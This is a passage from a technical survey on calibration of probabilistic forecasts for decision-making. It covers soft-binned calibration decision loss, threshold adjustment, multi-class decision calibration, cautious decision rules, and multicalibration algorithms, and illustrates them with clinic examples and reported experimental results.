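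This guarantee compares the noisy forecasts with nearby calibrated predictors. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* extends it to every rule for turning forecasts into actions, as long as the rule also receives noisy forecasts. In the rain example, someone who took the lower of the original forecasts to mean rain and the higher to mean no rain would be right every day, but the noise hides nearly all of the difference between the forecasts that this rule relies on.

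Bairaktari and colleagues have people round the forecasts instead. Their measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), takes three steps:

1. Round each forecast to a neighbouring multiple of 1/m, up or down at random, with chances that keep its average unchanged.
2. Estimate the CDL of the rounded forecasts, ignoring gaps that rounding alone could explain.
3. Choose m, a power of two, so that the result is about as large as the rounding error 1/m.

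The decision-maker rounds new forecasts in the same way and chooses the best response to the rounded value. For payoffs between 0 and 1, their swap regret is then at most four times the SCDL.

If the SCDL were 0.02, m would be 64. The clinic would round a forecast of 19.5% at random to either 18.75% or 20.3%, and would treat 48% of patients with that forecast. Forecasts below 18.75% or above 20.3% would lead to the same treatment as before. The clinic's losses range from 0 to 4, so its swap regret would be at most 4 × 4 × 0.02 = 0.32 per patient. Always rounding down would avoid treating similar patients differently by chance, but a tiny change in the forecasts could then change the measure abruptly.

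Rounding also makes the ordinary ECE usable, but less efficiently. With T cases and m possible values, the sampling error of the ECE is about √(m/T), because every value contributes to it. CDL depends mainly on values near a single threshold, so for a calibrated predictor its sampling error is only about m/T. With a million cases, and ignoring constants and logarithms, rounding to about 100 values is best for ECE and gives an error of about 0.01, while rounding to about 1,000 values is best for SCDL and gives an error of about 0.001.

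Bairaktari and colleagues compare the measures by how fast the estimation error shrinks:

| Measure | What the guarantee requires | Estimation error with T cases | Cases needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDL | Nothing further | Does not shrink | Impossible |
| Square root of smooth calibration error | Adding noise to forecasts | T^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| ECE of rounded forecasts | Rounding forecasts | T^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
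| Cutoff calibration error | Considering only monotone alternatives | T^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| SCDL | Rounding forecasts | T^(−1/2) × log T | Slightly more than 4 times as many |

The error of any measure that meets these requirements can shrink no faster than T^(−1/2), so SCDL is close to the limit. The logarithm still matters at realistic sample sizes. If the omitted constants were equal, SCDL's bound would be better than rounded ECE's only above about 20 million cases.

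Experimental results are more favourable. SCDL estimates varied less than the other measures' estimates in most settings. SCDL, ECE and the cutoff error all tracked swap regret when the best correction was monotone, but when it was not, SCDL still tracked swap regret and the cutoff error no longer did. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, that is meant to be testable and actionable. It also has to relax part of the guarantee for people who choose the exact best response.

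### Adjusting the threshold

Someone who knows roughly how large the calibration errors may be, but not their direction, cannot recalibrate the forecasts. Rothblum and Yona suggest changing the threshold for acting on the forecasts instead, to the one with the smallest worst-case regret relative to the best fixed threshold in hindsight.

Suppose every forecast may differ from the actual frequency by up to α. For a threshold t of at most one half, and α no greater than one half, the adjusted threshold is

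- t, if t is at least α
- 2t − α, if t is between α/2 and α
- 0, if t is at most α/2

Thresholds near 100% move upwards in the same way. The adjustment is needed only near the ends of the scale because frequencies cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. If the clinic's forecasts may be wrong by up to 10 percentage points, the actual frequency for a forecast of 20% could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. The possible errors are equally large on both sides of the threshold, so there is no reason to move it.

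If the forecasts may be wrong by up to 22 points, a forecast of 18% could mean a true risk anywhere from 0% to 40%. For patients with this forecast, the maximum loss is 5 × 0.2 = 1 each whether the clinic treats them and none is sick or leaves them untreated and 40% are sick. At any higher forecast, leaving patients untreated has the larger maximum loss, so the clinic should lower its treatment threshold to 18%.

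If α limits only the expected calibration error (ECE), the errors could be much larger for some patients than for others, and the adjustment is greater. For t below α, the formula is 1 + α − α/t, which gives the clinic a threshold of 12%. Rothblum and Yona assume that forecasts take a fixed number of values, which sets a minimum for this threshold and makes it possible to estimate the ECE.

A test of the adjustments used data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. A model trained on 80% of the patients was already well calibrated. Across 100 random divisions of the data, adjusting for the model's actual expected calibration error (ECE) gave a small gain in net benefit. Adjusting for its largest calibration error often reduced net benefit, because the error was large among the few patients with high forecasts.

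The model was less well calibrated when it had less training data, and adjustment then helped more. With plenty of data, assuming a large α lost much of the model's benefit. These results are averages over thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 100%, including extreme thresholds a clinic might never use. For an α of 0.05, the adjustment makes no difference at thresholds between 5% and 95%.

The researchers also tested a model that left out whether patients had lacked oxygen before or at admission. It was much worse calibrated for those who had, and at some thresholds using it for them was worse than using no model. Adjusting the threshold with an α of 0.2 effectively eliminated this harm.

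## What changes when there are many possible outcomes?

When there are many possible outcomes, checking full calibration, also called distribution calibration, can require more data than anyone could collect, because the cases that receive each distinct list of probabilities must be checked as a separate group. Suppose a predictor always assigns equal probability to half of the possible outcomes and zero to the rest. It can produce 252 different lists for 10 outcomes, 184,756 for 20 and about 138 billion for 40.

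Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum prove in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) that the number of cases needed to detect miscalibration grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. As in the earlier example of forecasts that never repeat, data cannot reveal miscalibration until some list of probabilities appears twice. With N equally common lists, the first repeat takes roughly √N cases. For the predictor above, that is about 370,000 cases with 40 outcomes and 340 million with 60.

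Merging similar lists does not solve the problem, because exponentially many lists still differ substantially from one another. Even estimating the smooth calibration error, which is easy for yes-or-no outcomes, requires exponentially many cases here.

### Checking the top class, or one class at a time

Researchers therefore usually check a weaker condition. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes two common choices, using "class" for a possible outcome. Top-class calibration, also called confidence calibration, concerns only the highest probability in each list. Among all cases where that probability is 40%, the most likely class must be correct 40% of the time. Class-by-class calibration applies to each class separately. Among all cases given a 30% chance of disease A, for example, 30% must have A, regardless of the other probabilities in the list.

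Both checks can succeed when the forecasts are badly wrong. Suppose each of a clinic's 300 patients has one of three diseases, and the predictor gives three different lists:

| Group of 100 patients | Forecast for A, B, C | Patients who have A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30%, 30%, 40% | 50, 10, 40 |
| 2 | 30%, 40%, 30% | 10, 40, 50 |
| 3 | 40%, 30%, 30% | 40, 50, 10 |

The top class has a probability of 40% in every group and is correct for 40 patients out of 100. The forecasts for each disease, taken separately, are also calibrated. For example, groups 1 and 2 both have a 30% forecast for A, and 60 of those 200 patients have it. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) recommends a stricter version of the top-class check, which is applied separately to the patients predicted to have each disease. This predictor passes that check too.

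Now suppose the clinic has a drug that cures A and B but harms patients with C. It loses 4 by leaving a patient with A untreated, 1 by leaving a patient with B untreated, and 4 by treating a patient with C. The losses for each group are as follows:

| Group | Expected if treated | Expected if not treated | Actual if treated | Actual if not treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 150 | 160 | 210 |
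| 2 | 120 | 160 | 200 | 80 |
| 3 | 120 | 190 | 40 | 210 |

The best response to the forecasts is to treat groups 2 and 3. The clinic expects to lose 390, but it loses 450. It would have lost 400 by ignoring the forecasts and treating everyone, and 280 by treating groups 1 and 3. So neither guarantee of calibration holds. The forecast for A is too low in group 1 and too high in group 2. These errors cancel when someone checks A alone, but not in the clinic's decision, because that decision also depends on B and C and differs between the two groups.

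Class-by-class calibration would be enough for a clinic whose losses depended only on whether a patient had A. It can fail for even simple questions that combine classes. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum describe an image classifier whose probabilities for "cat" and "dog" are each calibrated, although their sum is not a calibrated probability that the image shows one or the other.

### Decision calibration

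Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, ask for calibration only where it affects decisions. Take a class of loss functions L, which might contain the losses of every clinic that uses the predictor. Let ℓ and ℓ′ be any two losses in L with the same set of actions, and let a′(x) be the best response to the forecast p(x) under ℓ′. The predictor is decision calibrated for L if, for every such pair,

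E[ℓ(a′(x), ŷ)] = E[ℓ(a′(x), y)]

Here y is the actual outcome and ŷ is an outcome drawn at random from the forecast p(x). The left-hand side is the loss a decision-maker can compute in advance from the forecasts, and the right-hand side is the average loss they actually incur.

This gives two guarantees to anyone whose loss is in L. The first is that they can accurately estimate the loss from their own best response, which follows from setting ℓ′ = ℓ. Zhao and colleagues consider this useful because they may learn the outcome late or never, as when a hospital cannot follow up with its patients.

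The second guarantee is that nobody would do better by acting as if they had some other loss in L. A person's own best response has the lowest expected loss according to the forecasts. These expected losses are correct for both that response and the best response under the other loss, so the person's own best response also has the lower actual loss. This guarantee is weaker than the no-regrets guarantee of full calibration, which covers every rule based on the forecast.

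Different choices of L reproduce the familiar kinds of calibration. Zhao and colleagues prove that each kind in this table is equivalent to decision calibration for the decisions beside it:

| Kind of calibration | Decisions it serves |
|---|---|
| Top-class | Name a class or decline to answer, with a loss of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and a fixed amount between 0 and 1 for declining |
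| Class-by-class | Answer yes, answer no or decline, for one class at a time, with losses that depend only on whether that class occurs |
| Distribution calibration | Every decision |

Only the last row covers the three-disease clinic's decision. But distribution calibration also covers decisions with an enormous number of actions, which few people face. Zhao and colleagues therefore define L as all losses with at most K actions, and allow a small error ε relative to the size of the losses.

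Limiting the number of actions helps because each action's expected loss is a weighted sum of the listed probabilities. The best response therefore divides the possible lists into at most K regions with straight boundaries. Checking a decision only requires comparing the average forecast with the average outcome in each region, and a region can contain many cases even if no list ever repeats. The number of cases needed grows no faster than a fixed power of K, of the number of classes and of 1/ε. The tolerance is essential because requiring the averages to match exactly in every region with a straight boundary would amount to full calibration, even for K = 2.

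### The recalibration algorithm

The algorithm starts with an existing predictor and repeats four steps:

1. Find the division into K regions with straight boundaries for which the average forecasts and average outcomes differ most in total.
2. Stop if this total is at most ε.
3. In each region, subtract the average forecast from the average outcome.
4. Add the difference to every forecast in the region, adjusting the result if necessary so that it is still a valid list of probabilities.

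Each round reduces the squared error, so the algorithm stops after a number of rounds at most proportional to K/ε². With enough data, the final squared error is no higher than the original predictor's, apart from a small sampling error.

In the three-disease example with K = 2, separating any one group from the other two gives the same total difference. Suppose the algorithm first separates group 1. Its forecast for A was 20 percentage points too low and its forecast for B was 20 points too high, so the algorithm corrects both. In groups 2 and 3 together, the average forecast for A was 10 points too high and that for B was 10 points too low. If the second round separates group 2, the results are:

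| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Expected loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 30%, 30%, 40% | 30%, 40%, 30% | 40%, 30%, 30% | 390 | 450 |
| After one round | 50%, 10%, 40% | 20%, 50%, 30% | 30%, 40%, 30% | 400 | 400 |
| After two rounds | 55%, 15%, 30% | 10%, 40%, 50% | 35%, 45%, 20% | 280 | 280 |

After two rounds the clinic makes the best possible decision for each group, although two of the lists are still slightly wrong.

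Decision calibration does not make a predictor informative. The base-rate predictor gives every patient a one-in-three chance of each disease and is decision calibrated for every decision. With it, the clinic would treat everyone and lose 400, just as it expected. The algorithm therefore improves an existing predictor and limits its squared error, instead of looking for any predictor that meets the definition.

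Like any recalibration, the algorithm also cannot reduce the grouping loss within the original level sets.

### The 2021 experiments

Zhao and colleagues first tested the algorithm on HAM10000, a collection of skin images in seven diagnostic categories. They trained a neural network that was about 90% accurate, used about 15% of the images for recalibration and kept 10% for the final test. In one illustration, a hospital chose whether to treat each patient, with high losses for leaving malignant conditions untreated and moderate losses for treating harmless ones. The actual loss was usually much greater than the forecasts implied before recalibration, but the two almost matched afterwards.

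The main test used 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions each. All the methods started from forecasts already adjusted by temperature scaling. The algorithm reduced both the average and the largest gap between expected and actual loss more than Dirichlet calibration, an existing method for recalibrating whole lists of probabilities. Actual loss fell only slightly, so the algorithm improved estimates of loss more than it improved decisions. Accuracy rose by 0.40 percentage points and squared error fell by 0.010.

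The second test used networks trained on ImageNet and varied the number of classes from 10 to 1,000, with 40,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing. With 1,000 classes, the algorithm still narrowed the gap between expected and actual loss, but by less than with fewer classes. It also needed more rounds and was more likely to fit accidental patterns in the recalibration data. On average, the algorithm raised accuracy by 0.30 percentage points and reduced squared error by 0.00173. Dirichlet calibration deteriorated much more as the number of classes grew.

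Randomly generated losses test whether the method works for many different users, but they may not resemble the losses of real hospitals. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) used variations of the medical loss function from the skin-image example. Decision calibration lowered the loss from decisions, and then reconciling models with conflicting forecasts lowered it further. *Calibrating Where It Matters* (2024) takes the simpler approach of modifying temperature scaling to improve calibration in the range of forecasts that matters for the medical decision. This approach was also tested on skin images.

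### Computing time and later extensions

The first step of the algorithm is the hardest to compute. Zhao and colleagues replaced the sharp boundaries between regions with gradual ones, so that they could search for the worst division by making small improvements. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum point out that this search may fail. They prove that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no algorithm can perform the recalibration in polynomial time, even for two actions. Decision calibration may therefore require too much computing to be practical, even though it needs only a manageable amount of data.

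Projected smooth calibration is a proposed alternative that uses gradual boundaries in its definition. It guarantees that the total probability assigned to any set of classes, such as all the animals, is close to a calibrated forecast for that set. For a fixed tolerance, the computing time is polynomial in the number of classes, but it rises steeply as the tolerance shrinks.

In *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025) check only whether users can predict their own utility, without trying to ensure good decisions. For a given utility function, they group cases by the utility that the forecasts imply and find the range of values with the largest error. The precision of this check depends on the number of cases but not on the number of classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they measured the largest error over a set of utility functions that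 depended on a single class or on whether the correct class was among the top few. Their recalibration method reduced this error from 0.124 to 0.022, compared with 0.026 for Dirichlet calibration and 0.045 for temperature scaling.

They also drew 1,500 random utility functions from each of two broader families. Vector scaling, a recalibration method, gave the best results for utilities that depended on the rank of the correct class. It gave the worst results of any recalibration method for utilities that assigned a fixed value to each class, a difference that a single calibration score would not have shown.

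All of these methods assume that expected loss is a weighted sum of the numbers in the forecast. That is always true when the forecast lists the probability of every outcome, but it may not be when the forecast gives only an average. Suppose a hospital receives a forecast of the average amount of blood it will need, and suffers a large loss only if it runs out. It needs to know how often demand will exceed its stock, which it cannot work out from the average alone.

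*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends decision calibration to such nonlinear losses. The standard solution is to forecast additional quantities, such as the chance that demand exceeds each stock level, until a weighted sum of them gives the expected loss. The number of these quantities, m, may be very large or even infinite. Tang and colleagues prove that if people choose the exact best response, just checking decision calibration takes a number of cases that grows at least as fast as √m.

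The number of cases no longer depends on m if people choose actions at random, favouring those with lower estimated losses. Tang and colleagues study a rule in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × estimated loss), so a higher β brings the rule closer to the best response. For losses between 0 and 1, the randomness can add up to (1 + log |A|)/β to the regret, where |A| is the number of actions. With three actions and β = 20, this is about 0.10. As with adding noise to yes-or-no forecasts, making the decision somewhat less precise makes the guarantee possible to check.

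### Acting cautiously on partly calibrated forecasts

Many predictors satisfy some calibration conditions without being decision calibrated. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for cautious people who use such predictors. The rule maximizes average utility in the worst case among all sets of outcome frequencies consistent with the known conditions. It ignores the forecasts if nothing is known about their calibration. If the predictor is fully calibrated, only one set of frequencies is possible, and the rule is the best response to the forecast.

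Between these extremes, the cautious rule may depart from the best response. For example, the original clinic, with its 20% threshold, might have 60 patients with a forecast of 10% and 40 with a forecast of 30%. The clinic knows only that the forecasts are correct on average over all 100 patients, so 18 of them are sick. The best response is to treat only the second group, which loses 52 if the forecasts are exact. But all 18 sick patients could be in the first group, and the clinic would then lose 72 by leaving them untreated and 40 by treating healthy people, or 112 in total. Treating no one always loses 72, so the cautious rule is to treat no one, which is also the best response to the average forecast of 18%.

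If the clinic also knows that the forecasts are correct on average on each side of its threshold, the cautious rule is again the best response. Kiyani and colleagues prove this for any number of outcomes and actions. They use a slightly stronger version of decision calibration, which requires the average forecast to equal the average outcome among all cases that lead to the same action.

Under decision calibration, no other rule can guarantee a higher average utility than the best response to the forecasts. The average utility of the best response equals the value computed from the forecasts, whichever of the possible sets of frequencies is the true one. One possibility is that every forecast is exactly right, and in that case no other rule has a higher average utility.

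The three-disease clinic shows how this differs from the guarantee of full calibration. After one round of recalibration, its forecasts are decision calibrated for its own losses, and the best response is to treat everyone, which loses 400. Treating only groups 1 and 3 would actually lose 280, but the clinic cannot know this from the forecasts and their calibration. If the forecasts were exactly right, that rule would lose 410. The best response offers the best guarantee given what the clinic knows, but another rule based on the same forecasts may actually do much better.

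A decision with m actions requires only m such conditions, and a predictor can satisfy the conditions of several users at once. Additional calibration does not change the rule. The theorem assumes the conditions hold exactly and users want to maximize expected utility. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) derives a similar result for controllers that use forecasts to plan a sequence of actions. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary, so acting on the forecasts may still be the best cautious policy when it fails.

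Kiyani and colleagues tested the cautious rule on two data sets, using neural networks that predicted a single number between 0 and 1. In one, the number was daily bicycle rentals, and the decision was whether to provide 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 times the normal capacity. In the other, it was California house values, and the decision was how much to invest. The networks were not decision calibrated, but training a network to minimize squared error normally makes the product of its forecast and its error average to zero. The cautious rule relied only on this condition.

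The researchers measured average utility on ordinary test data, and then on outcomes altered to be as harmful as possible to one rule or the other without violating the condition:

| Data | Outcomes | Best response | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | Ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| | Worst for the best response | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| | Worst for the cautious rule | 0.402 | 0.410 |
| House values | Ordinary | 0.216 | 0.207 |
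| | Worst for the best response | 0.155 | 0.166 |
| | Worst for the cautious rule | 0.160 | 0.164 |

The cautious rule reduced utility by about 2% for bicycle rentals and 4% for house values under ordinary conditions. It raised utility by about 5% and 7%, respectively, when the outcomes were altered to be the worst possible for the best response. These gains confirm that the rule protects against the cases it was designed for, but not how often those cases occur. Both experiments also involved predicting only one number, so they did not test the rule on problems with many outcomes, where full calibration is hardest to achieve.

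## What does calibration within many groups add?

Checking calibration within groups can reveal differences in risk between patients who receive the same forecast. Suppose the clinic's 500 patients with a 10% risk have a normal blood count, and the 500 with a 50% risk have a high one. A forecast of 30% is right on average for all 1,000 patients, but it is 20 percentage points too high for the first group and 20 points too low for the second.

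A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is calibrated within every one of them. For each group S in the collection and each forecast v that occurs in it,

E[y | p(x) = v, x in S] = v

The groups may overlap, so one patient can belong to the groups for women, smokers and people over 60. The whole population is usually one of the groups, so a multicalibrated predictor is usually also calibrated in the ordinary sense.

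*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced calibration within many groups, or multicalibration, to prevent a form of discrimination. Suppose a lender gives every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the forecast is calibrated for the community, but members who would repay still cannot borrow. If the lender's data can identify those members, multicalibration can treat them as a separate group, and the forecast must then be calibrated for them too.

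Multicalibration extends both of calibration's guarantees for decision-makers to each group. If the predictor is multicalibrated for the two blood-count groups, a doctor who knows both the forecast and the blood count cannot do better than the best response to the forecast alone.

### Multiaccuracy

A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average forecast in each group equal the frequency of the outcome there:

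E[p(x) | x in S] = E[y | x in S]

Suppose a predictor forecasts a 50% risk for patients with a high blood count. Among patients with a normal count, it forecasts 0% for a random half and 20% for the other half. The average forecast is correct in both groups, so the predictor is multiaccurate. But the clinic treats the 250 patients with a forecast of 20%, although their risk is only 10%. The clinic's total loss is 575, compared with 450 if all the patients with a normal count had a forecast of 10%.

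Even a predictor that is both multiaccurate and calibrated overall may not be multicalibrated. Here is an example with 100 patients in each cell:

| Forecast | Men who are sick | Women who are sick |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 40 |
| 60% | 70 | 50 |

The forecasts of 30% and 60% match the actual frequencies for men and women together, and the average forecast of 45% is correct for each sex. But each forecast is 10 percentage points too high for one sex and 10 points too low for the other. The second clinic, whose threshold is 60%, treats the women with a forecast of 60%, although their actual frequency is 50%. It loses 150 by treating them and would lose only 100 by leaving them untreated.

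### Finding and correcting the errors

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave an algorithm that can start from any predictor. It sorts the forecasts into narrow bins and repeats three steps:

1. Find a group and a bin for which the average forecast differs from the outcome frequency by more than a chosen tolerance, ignoring combinations with very few cases.
2. Add the difference to every forecast in that combination, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
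3. Stop when no such combination remains.

The clinic needs two shifts:

| | Forecast for normal count | Forecast for high count | Squared error | Clinic's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 0.21 | 700 |
| After one shift | 10% | 30% | 0.19 | 450 |
| After two shifts | 10% | 50% | 0.17 | 450 |

The first shift produces the entire reduction in loss, because it lowers the forecasts for patients with a normal count to below the threshold. The second shift changes no treatment, but it corrects the loss the clinic expects from 550 to the actual 450.

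The algorithm must end because every shift lowers the squared error. In the chosen combination, let δ be the outcome frequency minus the average forecast. Adding δ to the forecasts changes the squared error there to

E[(y − p − δ)²] = E[(y − p)²] − 2δ × E[y − p] + δ² = E[(y − p)²] − δ²

since E[y − p] = δ. If the combination contains a share w of all cases, the overall squared error falls by wδ². In the clinic this is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02 for each shift.

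The squared error cannot fall below zero, which limits the number of shifts. A predictor that gives everyone 50% has a squared error of 0.25. If the algorithm knows the exact frequencies, uses a tolerance of 0.1, and ignores combinations with less than a thousandth of the cases, each shift lowers the error by at least 0.00001, so there can be at most 25,000 shifts. If it estimates the frequencies from data, each shift is guaranteed to lower the error by less, but the same argument applies.

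If all the cases in a bin have the same forecast and the frequencies are exact, no shift can make anyone's decisions worse. The patients in the combination all receive the same action as one another before and after the shift, but the action they receive afterwards is the best single action for them.

Shifting the forecasts for one group can worsen calibration in an overlapping group, so the algorithm may have to correct the same group several times. It produces an ordered list of corrections, which the clinic applies one at a time to the original forecast for a new patient, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) does in its experiments. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the gain in accuracy therefore comes with a more complex predictor.

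### Groups that reveal nothing

The improvement depends on which groups the clinic uses. If it divides its patients by whether they arrived on an odd or even date, each group contains 250 patients of each kind. The frequency is 30% in both groups, so the original forecast is already multicalibrated for these groups and the algorithm changes nothing.

A symptom that is loosely related to the blood count gives an intermediate result. In the earlier example, such a symptom split the patients into two regions with frequencies of 18% and 42%. The clinic would then treat only the patients in the second region and lose 650, which saves 50 of the possible 250.

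Groups that reveal nothing separately may reveal a great deal in combination. Suppose the risk depends on age and sex as follows, with 250 patients in each cell:

| | Under 50 | 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 10% | 50% |
| Men | 50% | 10% |

The frequency is 30% among women, among men, among younger patients and among older patients. A forecast of 30% for everyone is therefore multicalibrated for these four groups, and the clinic loses 700. If the collection of groups also includes the combinations of age and sex, the algorithm separates the two kinds of patient and the loss falls to 450.

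### Outcome indistinguishability

Multicalibration is a special case of outcome indistinguishability, a condition Dwork and colleagues defined in 2021. The condition compares each patient's actual outcome with a simulated one, drawn at random with the forecast as the probability of illness. A test takes a patient's record, forecast and outcome, and returns a number. The predictor satisfies the condition for a collection of tests if each test has the same average with actual and simulated outcomes.

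For a test T, the difference between the two averages is

E[(T(x, p(x), 1) − T(x, p(x), 0)) × (y − p(x))]

One test might return 1 for every sick patient with a normal blood count and 0 for everyone else. With the clinic's forecast of 30%, the simulation produces an average of 150 such patients, but the real data contain only 50. A test that counts all sick patients gives 300 in both cases, so it cannot detect the problem.

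Each familiar condition corresponds to a different choice of tests:

| What the tests may use, besides the outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| The forecast | Calibration |
| Membership of one group | Multiaccuracy |
| The forecast and membership of one group | Multicalibration |
| The loss from a best response, for a stated class of decisions | Decision calibration |
| The forecast and everything in x | Every forecast equals the true conditional probability |

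A designer can therefore choose the tests that matter for a particular use. Choosing suitable tests is also one way to make the same forecasts useful for many loss functions.

### Correcting forecasts by region

Perez-Lebel and colleagues proposed a simpler correction for groups that do not overlap. It divides the cases into regions and replaces each forecast with the outcome frequency among cases in the same region with the same forecast.

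If the frequencies are exact, this correction cannot lower anyone's expected utility. Someone who knows both the original forecast and the region can ignore the region, and the corrected forecast is all they need to choose the best action. Dividing the regions further cannot lower expected utility either. The correction also reduces the grouping loss by the variance of the new forecasts within the old level sets. In the clinic, regions based on the symptom would reduce the loss from 0.04 to 0.0256, and regions based on the blood count would remove it.

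The clinic could get the same decisions by keeping the original forecast and changing the threshold for each region. The correction lowers the forecast by 20 points for patients with a normal count, so raising their threshold from 20% to 40% would have the same effect. For patients with a high count, the threshold would fall to zero.

With limited data, a region can contain too few cases to give a reliable frequency. In the hate-speech experiments described earlier, Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore allowed at most five regions in each of 15 bins. They also applied the correction only where the estimated grouping regret was above 0.02, and otherwise used isotonic regression.

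The correction reduced regret compared with recalibration alone. It reduced regret less than stacking or refitting the model's last layer, but took less computing time. Estimating the grouping regret already requires finding the regions, so anyone who has estimated it can apply the correction without extra computing time.

### When does multicalibration help in practice?

A model that learned the relevant differences during training may have little left to correct. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested this with more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms. They used five tables of data, such as census and credit records, along with two collections of text and two of images. For each data set they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, mostly by attributes such as race, sex and age.

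The researchers compared the original multicalibration algorithm and a newer family of algorithms against ordinary recalibration and no correction. Multicalibration needs data that the model has not been fitted to, so they set aside between 5% and 100% of the training data for it. Uncorrected models could train on all of the data. The researchers mainly measured the largest calibration error in any group, using a smoothed version of the ECE.

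On tabular data, multicalibration brought no statistically significant improvement for simple neural networks. For models that were already well calibrated, it usually reduced the error by between 0 and 0.01, except on a set of mortgage applications, where the error fell by 0.03 to 0.07. Models that tend to be badly calibrated, such as naive Bayes, almost always improved by at least 0.05, but isotonic regression often did about as well.

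Multicalibration was more useful for text and images, where the original algorithm reduced the largest group error in five of six experiments. In one of them, which used images of tissue, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Four other results show how much the benefit varied:

| Data and model | No correction | Original multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical visits, neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
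| Medical visits, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| Online comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Product reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

On the medical data, the original algorithm gave identical results for all six kinds of model. This suggests that its best setting used all the data for the correction and left none for training, so the starting model made no difference. The algorithm's accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 86.4% for the uncorrected neural network. On product reviews, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%.

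Hansen and colleagues also found that the algorithms were sensitive to their settings and prone to fitting chance patterns in the data. Their conclusions were much the same when they used a second set of groups for the tabular data. But the study measured calibration and accuracy, not the losses from decisions based on the forecasts.

Later work is more favourable. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. Users list features, such as age and country, instead of defining groups. The method then repeatedly trains a collection of small decision trees on those features and the current forecast, and stops when the error on separate data no longer falls.

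On 11 public data sets, MCGrad reduced calibration error across a very large set of groups by an average of 56%, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original algorithm. For a few groups chosen in advance, the reductions were 54%, 16% and 36%, respectively. All the methods started from logistic regression, a simple model that leaves much for decision trees to improve. The measure reflects both the size of an error and the strength of the statistical evidence for it. These percentages are therefore not directly comparable with the results of Hansen and colleagues.

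Tests on Meta's models are more informative, because many of them were already sophisticated. In live trials, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. It also made the forecasts better at separating positive from negative cases, which Platt scaling cannot do because it preserves the order of the forecasts. On another 120 models, MCGrad reduced the ECE in 86% of cases, with a median reduction of 54%. It reduced log loss in 89% of cases, but the median reduction was only 1.4%. In the worst tenth of cases, the ECE rose by at least 7.6%. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and attributed most of the failures to mistakes in setting up the training and test data.

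Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) prove in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* that methods of this kind produce a multicalibrated predictor if the models trained in each round can make a separate correction for every combination of group and forecast interval. The methods must still round the forecasts once at the end, because the calibration error could otherwise be arbitrarily large.

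### How much data does it take?

The original algorithm reuses the same data many times, and each shift determines which combinations it checks next. An accidental pattern in the data can therefore influence later shifts. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues controlled this problem by adding noise to the algorithm's queries, a technique from research on privacy. If α is the allowed error within each group and γ is the smallest group's share of the population, the number of cases they needed was proportional to

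log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

Multiaccuracy needs far less data, about log(number of groups) / (α² × γ), because the combinations to check are known from the start.

More recent work measures the error as the largest group-weighted ECE, written ε. According to Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, standard algorithms that repeatedly shift the forecasts need at least about 1/ε⁴ cases, while an optimal algorithm needs about 1/ε³. Until 2026, every known optimal algorithm produced a randomized predictor, which could give two patients with identical records different forecasts.

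Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, gave the first algorithm that reaches the optimal rate with a deterministic predictor. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it needs

(1/ε + log(number of groups)) / ε²

cases. The best earlier guarantee for a deterministic predictor required about 1/ε⁶. For an error of 0.05, 1/ε³ is 8,000 and 1/ε⁶ is 64 million. Extra groups add little to the requirement. At the same error, going from a thousand groups to a million raises the formula's value by only about a quarter.

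A randomized predictor can lose its calibration if we fix its random choices in advance, so that each record always gets the same forecast. Suppose half of all patients have record A and are never sick, and the other half have record B and are always sick. For record A, a randomized predictor forecasts 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise. It does the reverse for record B. The predictor is calibrated, because the frequency of illness among patients given each forecast matches that forecast. But if it always forecasts 1/3 for record A and 2/3 for record B, both forecasts are wrong by 1/3.

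Noarov and Roth solve this by using how often each record appears in the data. For a common record, they can estimate the outcome frequency within a narrow range, and they allow only forecasts near that range. They allow a wider range of forecasts for rare records, because each such record has little effect on the overall error. They then fix one random choice for each small set of records. The same method achieves outcome indistinguishability for any finite collection of tests, with about log(number of tests)/ε² cases.

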